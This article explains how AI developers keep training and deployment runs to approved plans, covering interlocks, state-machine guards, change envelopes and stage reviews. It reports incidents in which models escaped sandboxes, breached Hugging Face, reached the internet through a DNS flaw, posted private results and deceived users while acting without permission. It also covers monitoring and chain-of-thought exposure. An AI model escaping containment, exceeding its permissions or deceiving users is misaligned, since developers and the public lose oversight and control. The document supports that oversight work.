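# Keeping AI training and deployment runs to their approved plan: human checks and automated interlocks

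## Run plans, approvals and the two ways of enforcing them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models with very large computations that run for weeks or months, then test and deploy them in further runs. Before a run starts, people at the company agree on which data goes in, what the model can access while it runs, which tests come first and who has to sign off. A run plan is the approved description of a training, evaluation or deployment run, covering its steps, their order, their limits and who approves them. A step is a single action in the plan, such as starting a training phase or loading a new dataset.

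Approval alone does not make a run follow its plan. Raj reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that OpenAI's research jobs are decentralised and change often. What runs can therefore drift from what anyone agreed to. Developers have two broad ways of preventing this. In human verification, a person confirms that a step's preconditions (what must be true before it starts) hold, or that someone did the step correctly, before work continues. An interlock is a mechanism that makes a step impossible until stated conditions hold.

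### How developers make and release a model

A model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

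The base model then goes through post-training, which includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt (called an episode), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer, or grader, can be another AI model. In many of these tasks the model writes and runs code or uses other software tools, so an unfinished model is acting on real computers. Developers therefore keep it in a sandbox, a computing environment with little or no access to anything outside.

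An evaluation is a run that tests a model without changing it. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results are good enough. Along the way they save checkpoints, copies of the model at a given moment, so they can resume a run or roll it back. Checkpoints also let people examine a model before it is finished. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a November 2026 agreement under which OpenAI gives selected training checkpoints to Apollo Research, an outside group that will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers.

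Deployment means putting the model to practical use. It is external when customers or the public get access, and internal when the company's own employees use the model for their work. Internal deployment is in some respects no less risky. At OpenAI, employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policy.

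The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in practice these steps often overlap and repeat, so a developer has to define "the next stage" before anyone can enforce it.

### What developers approve before each part

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. All training and most testing happen in the research stage, so a training plan needs approvals within that stage.

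Before pretraining, developers decide whether and when to start building a more capable model. They can't test the new model yet, so they have to rely on forecasts and on what earlier models did. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic said the delay was not connected to any security incident.

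Approvals are best documented for reinforcement learning runs, mostly because things went wrong there. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs gave more evidence that the model behaves as intended. The following month, the company published guidelines under which a developer would write a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run and several senior leaders would each hold a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

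A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to carry out. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it for a system intended for deployment in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines extend it to training a system that does not exist yet, where the argument is harder to make. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*), so they are unlikely to resemble the documents an aircraft maker would file.

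Evaluations need approval too, though this is easy to overlook because a test sounds harmless. The most serious incident of 2026 in this area, in July, began in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* recounts that AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks on their own) got around the restrictions that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused a whole class of research jobs and reviewed each one to decide which could safely resume.

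Approval for external deployment depends on what the model can do and how it behaves. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next level up, "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

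The evaluation group METR compared twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Some companies have since replaced their policies, and California law now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. These policies are general, and outsiders rarely see anything as specific as a plan for a single run.

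### Four kinds of deviation

A deviation is any difference between what the plan allows and what the run does. Four kinds are worth distinguishing because a check that catches one can be useless against another.

- A skipped step. The plan requires a review of every new dataset, and a team loads one that nobody reviewed.
- Steps in the wrong order. Staff do attack the sandbox on purpose to find its holes, as planned, but only after the training run inside it has started.
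- A step outside its limits. The right step happens at the right time and does something the plan rules out, such as using more data, more access or more information than it should.
- A step done on a false assumption. Everybody believes that a precondition holds, and it doesn't.

The best-known case of an exceeded limit concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors check this text for signs of bad intent. If the reward function also reads it, training can teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, and monitors can no longer rely on it. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, describes how a technical error at Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview.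 The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. The article credited OpenAI with apparently avoiding the problem. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI then built an automatic scan of its past training runs and found that some of its graders had also been reading chains of thought.

(Granted, Redwood also points out that Anthropic did not lean much on readable reasoning in its safety argument at the time, and does not treat these errors as typical of the company's safety work.)

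An approved plan can rest on a false assumption. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet from an environment that was supposed to have no access to it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Requiring someone to sign a form that read "network isolated" would not have prevented the breach, because the signer would have believed the statement was true.

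The four categories overlap somewhat. Anthropic's staff presumably also assumed that the reward function could not see the reasoning, so that case includes a false assumption. An earlier model, Opus 4, falls outside all four categories. Its chain of thought was exposed too, but Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it, which would mean there was no settled plan to deviate from.

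### Railway signals and trapped keys

Railways faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. At a junction, movable rails (points, or switches in North America) send a train one way or the other, and a signal shows the driver whether to proceed. The signaller has to set the points before clearing the signal. Otherwise, a train can arrive at points that are set the wrong way.

One safeguard is human verification, in which a railway signaller or a colleague looks at the points before the signaller pulls the signal lever. This works as long as someone looks every time and sees the position of the points correctly.

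The other safeguard is the interlocking, which British railways had begun to install by the 1840s. In the mechanical version, the levers for points and signals connect to a grid of steel bars. While the points lever is in the wrong position, a bar blocks the signal lever, so a signaller who forgets the order or is in a hurry cannot move it. Once the signal has cleared for a train, the points also stay locked until the train has passed, or until the signaller has withdrawn the signal and an approaching train has had time to stop.

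Later, powered systems introduced a problem that matters a great deal for software. When a motor moves the points from a distance, the position of the lever no longer proves the position of the rails, because the motor may have failed. Engineers therefore added a return signal from the track. The lever cannot complete the movement that frees the next lever until the equipment outside confirms that the points moved. Without that confirmation, the interlocking would enforce the order of the commands even if the points had not moved. This is the false assumption again, and the remedy is to measure the actual state of the equipment.

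A trapped-key interlock is the simplest way to force an order, and it needs no electronics at all. Take an electric kiln with a lockable door and a power switch that share one key. While the power is on, the switch holds the key and nobody can pull it out. Turning the power off releases the key, which then opens the door. As long as the key is out of the switch, the power cannot come back on, and the key only returns to the switch once the door is locked. The worker needs no checklist, because the key can be in only one place. (The scheme fails if somebody has cut a duplicate.)

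### Order, permission and stopping

Software for AI runs can borrow from these devices in three easily confused ways. Suppose a plan has three steps: staff review the dataset, a team tests the sandbox by attacking it, and training starts.

A sequence interlock blocks the start of training until the earlier steps have been completed in order. An authorization check tests only whether the job is currently permitted. If a manager has granted permission but the sandbox test never took place, the sequence interlock blocks the job and the authorization check allows it. OpenAI's Control Room, which cuts research jobs off from model output once somebody has withdrawn their permission, is an authorization check. Raj reports that jobs involving AI agents must also have an approved safety case attached, but it is up to the approvers to make sure the steps behind that approval happened in order.

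An automatic stop halts a run already under way when a condition is violated, like the railway device that brakes a train after it passes a red signal. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. Such stops are valuable, but they act only after the wrong step has begun, and only if something detects the violation. An automatic stop would have missed the 8% of episodes with exposed reasoning unless someone had connected it to a test for exposed reasoning.

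### Two questions, usually asked together

Human judgement and interlocks mostly address different questions. The first is whether someone with the knowledge and authority to decide has judged the run acceptable, and the second is whether the run matches the one they approved. People can check both, with varying reliability. An interlock can check only the second, and only for conditions that someone has put into a form a machine can test.

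Human checks and automated interlocks can make up for each other's weaknesses. A committee may wisely decide that graders must not see a model's reasoning, but that decision doesn't stop a line of code from showing it to them. An interlock enforces the plan it is given, even if the plan is poor. Before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run that used tools, so perfect enforcement of that plan would have left the same runs unmonitored.

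In practice, developers combine human checks with automated interlocks, and the interesting design choice is often what happens when nobody is available to respond. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in August, a serious alert pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If nobody responds, the run continues. Under the September guidelines, staff still judge alerts, but the run pauses if nobody responds.

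### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the direct evidence from AI developers dates from 2026 and consists of incidents and companies' accounts of their own systems, some of it second-hand through the press. An incident is good evidence that a particular failure can happen, but not of how often it happens, because outsiders do not know how many runs went to plan or how many deviations went unnoticed. Published policies and guidelines are even weaker evidence of practice, since they describe what a company intends to do.

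Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what kind of attack to look for. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent performance results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has ended jobs or acted on false alerts.

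Controlled studies, which compare work with and without a given check, come from medicine and other industries. Their findings apply best to AI runs where the weak point is human attention, because engineers get tired and trust their colleagues much as nurses and signallers do. They apply less well to containment, because a model, unlike a train, can look for faults in the system that constrains it. The model in the September incident found such a fault and used it.

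## Writing a plan whose steps can be checked

Approvals tend to start as prose. Suppose a manager writes that a reinforcement learning run may start "after the data review, once the sandbox is secure". Everyone at the meeting knows roughly what this means, but three weeks later the engineer who has to start the run can't tell from it which version of the data the reviewers checked, how anyone established that the sandbox was secure, or what to do if it isn't. A program would be even less able to interpret it.

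A checkable plan gives the same five pieces of information for every step:

- the preconditions
- the evidence that proves each of them
- the limits that apply while the step runs
- the person who approves it
- what happens if a check fails

Developers already have much of the information a run plan needs. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a company could disclose to governments and the public before a frontier training run, including the expected dates and computing power, the datasets, the expected capabilities, the security measures and who will evaluate the model. Belfield argues that companies hold all of this information anyway. Turning such a list into a run plan mostly means making it stricter, for instance by replacing the forecast of computing power with a maximum.

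Writing a checkable plan also means replacing adjectives with observations. "Secure" might become "every attempt to connect from inside the sandbox to an outside address failed, in a test less than 24 hours old". "Reviewed" might become "the data lead signed this exact version". Engineers identify the version by its hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, which changes if anything in the file changes. A matching hash shows that the run is loading the data somebody reviewed, but not that the review was done well.

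### The plan as a state machine

Software engineers have a standard way of writing down a process like this, called a state machine. It lists the states (the situations a run can be in), the permitted transitions (the moves from one state to another) and a guard on each transition (a condition that must hold before the move). The run is in exactly one state at a time. Any move not listed is forbidden, so the plan's writers don't have to foresee every wrong order someone might take the steps in.

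In symbols, let T be the set of permitted transitions, g the guard on a particular transition, and E the evidence on record at that moment. The run may move from state s to state s′ only if

(s, s′) is in T, and g(E) is true.

The first half of the rule catches skipped steps and steps in the wrong order. For example, if every path to training includes a network test, no run can start training without one. The guard catches steps that exceed their limits or rest on a false assumption, but only if the evidence measures the actual condition being checked.

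A state records something that happened, and that record can become out of date. Say a team tests the network on Monday, a colleague changes a setting on Tuesday, and training starts on Wednesday with the run still in the state "network tested". The guard should therefore test the condition again when the run is about to change state, or at least confirm that nothing the condition depends on has changed.

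### A worked example

The following plan is invented. A company wants to use reinforcement learning to make a model better at fixing software bugs. It measures computing power in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), and its plan has seven main states joined by six steps:

Approved → Data frozen → Network tested → Grader tested → Training → Evaluation → Internal use

The run can also move between "Training" and "Paused", go back a step in the cases given in the table's last column, and move from any state to "Ended". M marks a precondition a machine can test, and J marks one that needs judgement.

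| Step | Preconditions | Evidence | Limits | Approver | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the dataset | The data contains no evaluation questions (M). The tasks teach nothing that the plan rules out (J). | Scan report; reviewer's signature on the dataset's hash | 40,000 tasks | Data lead | Remove the faulty tasks, then scan and review again |
| 2. Test network isolation | The dataset's hash matches the signed one (M). The list of escape routes to try is thorough (J). | Hash; security engineer's signature on the list | No model in the sandbox during the test | Security lead | Stay at "Data frozen" |
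| 3. Test the grader | Every outbound connection failed (M). The sandbox settings have not changed since (M). | Connection log; hash of the settings | 500 trial episodes, with no change to the weights | None | Repair the sandbox and go back to step 2 |
| 4. Start training | No chain of thought reached the grader (M). The network test is less than 24 hours old (M). The safety case is convincing (J). | Log of the grader's input; test log; signed safety case | 100,000 chip-hours | Research lead and safety lead | Do not start |
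| 5. Evaluate the checkpoint | The meter reads 100,000 chip-hours and training has stopped (M). The tests are the approved version (M). | Usage record; hashes of the tests and the checkpoint | 5,000 chip-hours, no internet access | None | Hold the checkpoint |
| 6. Release for internal use | The scores are below the plan's danger thresholds (M). The tests brought out the model's full ability (J). The remaining risk is acceptable (J). | Scores tied to the checkpoint's hash; signed report | 200 named employees | Release committee | Lock the checkpoint and write a new plan |

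Suppose an engineer asks to start training straight after the network test. The run is in the state "Network tested", and no permitted transition leads from there to "Training", so the software refuses without checking any evidence. The next day the grader test is complete, and the engineer asks again. The transition now exists, but the guard fails because the network test is 30 hours old. The engineer repeats the network test and starts the run without having to involve a manager.

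Step 3 addresses the fault that exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. Engineers plant an unusual phrase in the model's reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives. If a fault affects 8% of episodes at random, a trial of 50 episodes has about a 1.5% chance of missing it, and a trial of 500 will almost never miss it. The trial also has to draw on the same mix of tasks as the run, because if the fault affects only one type of task and the trial contains none of that type, even 500 episodes won't reveal it.

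### Preconditions that need judgement

A machine can test nine of the fourteen preconditions in the example. For the other five, software can only confirm that the right person signed the right version of a document. It cannot check whether the safety lead found the safety case convincing or even read it. Once a judgement is recorded as a signature field, it looks just like the automatic checks around it, which is a good reason to keep the J in the plan.

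Developers can make some of the judgements in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a statement of how much risk is tolerable, for example a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Because no program can test that statement, the paper translates it into pairs of thresholds, one for a measurable sign of danger (such as the model's score on certain tasks) and one for a measurable sign of protection (such as how often containment works). If the model reaches the danger threshold and the protection doesn't meet its own, development goes on hold.

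Software can apply such a rule instantly, but somebody still has to decide which score corresponds to a 10% chance. Campos and colleagues use risk models and expert estimates to do this. The judgement is no more certain than before, but the experts have time to think and make it before anyone has seen the model's results.

### Evaluation points set in advance

Step 5 in the example begins when a meter reaches a number that the approvers chose before training. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls such a moment a trigger point. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

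Under Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter, a developer has to describe and justify its trigger points. Under Measure 1.2, it carries out "lighter-touch model evaluations" at those points, in addition to a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. It can define the points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, the compute the model uses when it answers, or affordances (roughly, the model's tools and permissions).

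The Code lets developers set the numbers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) supplies some. Its hypothetical developer runs an evaluation each time effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubles, after every phase of post-training, and before giving new teams access to the model or giving the model new tools. Software could detect all of these triggers. The developer also runs an evaluation before the model runs "significant internal operations", but somebody has to decide which operations are significant. METR offers the draft as an example and does not recommend it.

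If a plan schedules an evaluation each time compute doubles, and one falls halfway through the run's compute budget, the next won't come until the end. That may be acceptable if capabilities grow slowly relative to compute, but the people writing the plan should choose it knowingly.

They also have to decide whether training waits for the results. Measure 1.2 does not settle this. Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed with development only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but an evaluation can take days, and the run must either continue or pause in the meantime. In the invented plan, training stops before the evaluation starts. I expect most of the pressure to be to keep training, since there is usually a plausible reason to test a promising run next week instead.

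Two other parts of the European Commission's Code are useful for writing guards. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin around risk thresholds, partly because an evaluation may not bring out everything a model can do. Measure 7.2 requires developers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for accepting the risk would no longer hold. This report is due before the model goes on the market, but a run plan could list the same conditions as grounds for pausing.

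### Why an exact script fails

Long runs make it impractical to go further and write the plan as an exact script, with every setting fixed from start to finish. Such a script would let software check the run against it line by line and treat any difference as a deviation.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ten days of training on 1,000 GPUs that consisted of 28 separate runs. Faults caused some of the interruptions, and deliberate changes to the training method caused others. Over three months and 778,135 jobs, the company recorded 9,582 manual restarts to adjust code or data. That is only about one for every 81 jobs, but most of those jobs were presumably far smaller than a frontier run. Engineers would have the same reasons to restart any training that lasts for months: settings that worked in small tests turn out to be inefficient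 at full scale, the mix of data changes between phases, and batches of data that destabilise the model are skipped.

Reinforcement learning is at least as hard to control. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that supervise a training run and adjust it as it goes. One run, which trained a coding model for 14.7 days, failed 11 times and resumed from a checkpoint each time. The agents cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, from 5 millionths to 2 millionths. One of their repairs caused a new failure, and they had to undo part of that repair.

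In a separate run on mathematics problems, the agents corrected the grader four times during training because it mishandled some answer formats. They also limited how far the model could drift. Accuracy rose from about 66% to 73%, while a comparison run that kept its original settings fell to 56%. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage because the researchers deliberately chose a flawed starting recipe. But real recipes have flaws too, and a team following an exact script would have to keep training with a grader it knew was wrong.

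Requiring a new approval for every restart would solve this, but waiting for approval could prolong downtime. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of pretraining on 504 GPUs, reports a median downtime of 3.3 hours for 17 manual recoveries and 1.9 hours for four automatic ones. That comparison is limited because four cases are very few and automatic retries work best on faults that go away by themselves. The longest manual recovery, at 53 hours, is more informative. The long delays came from failures at night or on weekends, when approvers are also hard to reach.

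### Approved envelopes

The usual answer is an approved envelope, a set of changes that the approvers accept in advance. A change inside the envelope needs no new approval. A change outside it requires an amendment to the plan. The envelope for the invented run might allow the team to:

- restart from any checkpoint of this run, once the network test has passed again
- set the learning rate anywhere between 1 and 5 millionths
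- remove faulty tasks, up to 2% of the original 40,000 in total, but not add any
- repair the grader, if step 3 passes again before training resumes

Without the words "in total", the team could remove 2% of the remaining tasks at every restart, and over 28 restarts it could remove about 43% of the dataset without leaving the envelope.

Budgets need the same care and should count repeated steps, because rolling a run back to a checkpoint means redoing work. Tang and colleagues also tested a general-purpose coding agent as supervisor, and 122 of the 273 training steps in that run repeated earlier ones after a rollback. A budget that counted only new progress would have let the run use 81% more steps than the budgeted number.

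In the state machine, the run stays in "Training" unless a change needs a restart, in which case it goes through "Paused" and the guard on the return to "Training" can repeat the relevant tests. AutoRL divides changes in a similar way. Its agents can change certain settings live through a single control file, and the software rejects any live change that touches other files. Changes to training code or data loading require a stop and a restart from a checkpoint.

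The right boundary depends on what the approvers are worried about. In AutoRL, researchers control the objectives, new data sources and the budget for later stages, and the evaluation procedure stays fixed. The agents may rewrite the reward function within the scope the researchers set. That is sensible if the aim is a better score, but for safety, the reward function is one of the last things I would leave open, since a small change there could expose the chain of thought. One proposed change in AutoRL was meant to remove one penalty but would also have disabled another under certain conditions. A reviewing agent noticed this before the change took effect. In the invented plan, a repaired grader therefore has to pass step 3 again.

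### Interactive Training 2

*Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that comes close to an envelope in code. The training program registers which settings can be changed, each with a data type and, optionally, a permitted range. It also registers which actions can be requested, such as running an evaluation or saving a checkpoint. People, scripts and AI agents all submit requests to the same queue.

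The training program picks up requests only at control points, places in the code where a change is safe, and applies them before the next training step. A journal records each request with its source and time, then records whether it succeeded. Only people may request destructive actions or change the AI agent's configuration, and the training program can hide other risky actions from the agent.

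The software is less suitable for enforcing a plan because it changes any requested number outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value and carries on. With a maximum learning rate of 0.01, a request for 0.5 becomes 0.01. The run stays within its limits but uses a setting that nobody requested. Refusing the request would be better, because a request outside that range suggests that somebody has misunderstood the plan or is trying to get around it.

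The approvers also have to set the ranges. The code example that accompanies the software permits any learning rate from 0 to 0.01, while the walkthrough for a small language model uses about 0.00003. A range that wide catches little besides typing errors.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the system on five small training tasks, in which an AI agent made 1,207 successful changes and other requests. The demonstration shows that one interface can handle many kinds of change, but it did not test whether the limits hold against someone determined to get past them. For high-stakes use, the paper recommends adding approval gates, resource budgets and rollback policies.

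### One approval for a whole campaign

A chemistry laboratory has tried the complete arrangement on real equipment, with one human approval followed by automatic checks on every request. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent choose which of 28 chemical samples to measure and in what order. Before the campaign, a researcher approved its objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume of each injection, the maximum number of injections and the samples the agent could use. A separate switch allowed the agent to act. The agent then needed no approval for individual measurements, but software checked each submission against the approved limits and the instrument's state.

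The arrangement saved the researcher a good deal of attention. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. Over the campaign it made 465 tool calls, and the software rejected or deferred 12 of them. One was an attempt to measure a sample before the researcher had switched the agent on. The others were mostly duplicate calls and conflicts over use of the instrument.

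None of the 12 involved an unapproved method or an exceeded budget. The checks clearly worked as traffic control, but the campaign hardly tested whether they could enforce limits on methods and budgets. They also did not assess whether an experiment was chemically hazardous, which the system left to people.

The weak point turned out to be the approval itself. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval procedure. Every later check then enforced the new limit as if somebody had formally approved it. (In the end the campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the old limit would have been enough.)

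Nobody had bad intentions here, and the researcher was entitled to make the decision. But limits can't reliably constrain a run if the record of them is easy to change. A run plan needs a quick, official way to amend its limits, and the people and programs carrying out the run should not be able to edit them directly.

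## Safety reviews before a run moves to its next stage

A mistake at step 6 of the invented plan, release for internal use, can do more harm than a mistake at any of the five earlier steps. A failed network test delays the run by a day, but a badly behaved model released to 200 employees can change the company's code and read its internal messages before anyone notices. Developers therefore hold a stage review before moves like this one, in which a person or committee decides whether the model may enter the next stage.

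Software can enforce the decision about whether a run moves to its next stage, but the decision itself is mostly judgement. Its value depends on who prepares the evidence, who makes the decision and who can overrule it.

### OpenAI's advisory group

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff first write a Capabilities Report, which includes the results of automated tests. Each test has a cutoff score, set beforehand, that suggests the model may have reached a danger threshold. If the model has reached one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), the protections against this harm, how well they work and how much risk remains.

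The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It can't approve or stop a release itself, because that decision belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. That person can also decide without the group's participation, so members can't delay a release by responding slowly.

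OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decision. It gained this power in December 2023, shortly after it briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. In 2024 the board's Safety and Security Committee also gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*.

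The framework mainly concerns deployment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent for internal use that is substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also covers an existing model if its conditions of use change significantly, for instance because customers can now train it further. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model.

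OpenAI's account of November 2026 describes a broader process, with a safety review before each new stage. Reviewers judge whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. During research they rely mostly on the sandbox and monitoring, because they know less about how the model behaves. The account is vaguer about who decides. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, but the account doesn't specify who conducts the review when the group doesn't.

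Whether use is internal or external also matters legally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which binds the company under California's law, requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks. However, its risk assessments apply to models deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. If OpenAI skipped a review before internal use, it might therefore break its own policy without breaking the framework that the law enforces.

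### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to tie safeguards to numbered safety levels. Version 3.0 mostly replaces the levels with a requirement to make a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the most meaningful parts are the regular public risk reports, a published plan for future safety work and a set of veto points. For big advances in capability, the veto points give a say to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board.

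On paper, that is a stronger set of vetoes than OpenAI's. But thezvi objects that the policy contains no gate before deployment, so "you can just release things". The risk reports come out every three to six months, on their own schedule. When Anthropic releases a new model, it has to explain how the model changes the latest report. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to do so after realising that an explanation is necessary. Anthropic could therefore use a model internally for weeks before writing down why that is safe.

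Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a review before internal deployment. The objection is about what the policy requires of the company, and Anthropic may well do more. The review matters because on 15 July 2026, the last day the report covers, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model.

Google DeepMind makes the review depend on the model's capabilities. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before launching the model externally. For levels that concern the automation of AI research, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. A model that stays below every level doesn't need such a review, so if an evaluation missed that a model had reached a level, the company would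 get no warning and hold no review.

### Reviews that held

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of a safety review stopping a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model deceived users, went ahead without permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even though this might be unsafe.

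This was a fairly easy test of the review, though. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old, so OpenAI already had a new model to sell. A model that misreports its own work is also a worse product. Altman described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business. The company also didn't write off its investment, since it hopes to train later models from the same base model. A harder test would be a model that customers badly want and that is dangerous to people other than its users.

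Claude Mythos was closer to that. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited group of partners for defensive work. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the delay probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. Amodei was defending Anthropic against a critic and had every reason to stress what it gave up, but withholding a product from most customers for four months is a real sacrifice.

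Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, also in 2026, came at an earlier point than either of these decisions. Anthropic delayed for security reasons, and no test of the models can have prompted the decision because they did not exist yet. Before pretraining is a good time to be strict about security, because there are no weights to steal yet and no expensive run to interrupt.

### Reviews that came late or missed something

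Reviews have also failed, and the oldest reported case concerns GPT-4. In 2023, OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. Both companies needed the board's approval to deploy models above a certain capability level, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft had tested the model on users in India without the board's approval.

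The board was responsible for deployment and had no say over whether to train a model. People running a small trial in one country may not have considered it a deployment. A run plan can prevent that misunderstanding by stating how many users, and what kind, make a test a release.

In a milder lapse, Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days late. It acknowledged this when it revised its scaling policy in October 2024, and said it had used the extra time to improve the evaluations. The delay hardly matters, but the public knows about it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and a company with more to hide might not have done so.

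In July 2026, OpenAI had to withdraw an unreleased model from internal use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that, among other incidents, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. If OpenAI reviewed the model before giving it to employees, the reviewers either missed this tendency or didn't treat it as a reason to wait. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra listed "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the company's new precautions. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. "Blocking" presumably means employees don't get the model until it passes.

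A review can also happen on time and still approve a false claim. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which the company hadn't noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic then raised its rating of that risk, including for the period it had already assessed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The title of an article in The Next Web indicates the scale: *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

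This happened without anyone overruling a committee. The people assessing the risk believed that the filters covered all the traffic. An automated test could have exposed the mistake by sending a forbidden question through every route into the model each day and raising an alarm if an answer came back. In a stage review, each safeguard in the safety case should therefore come with a recent measurement, like the network test in the invented plan.

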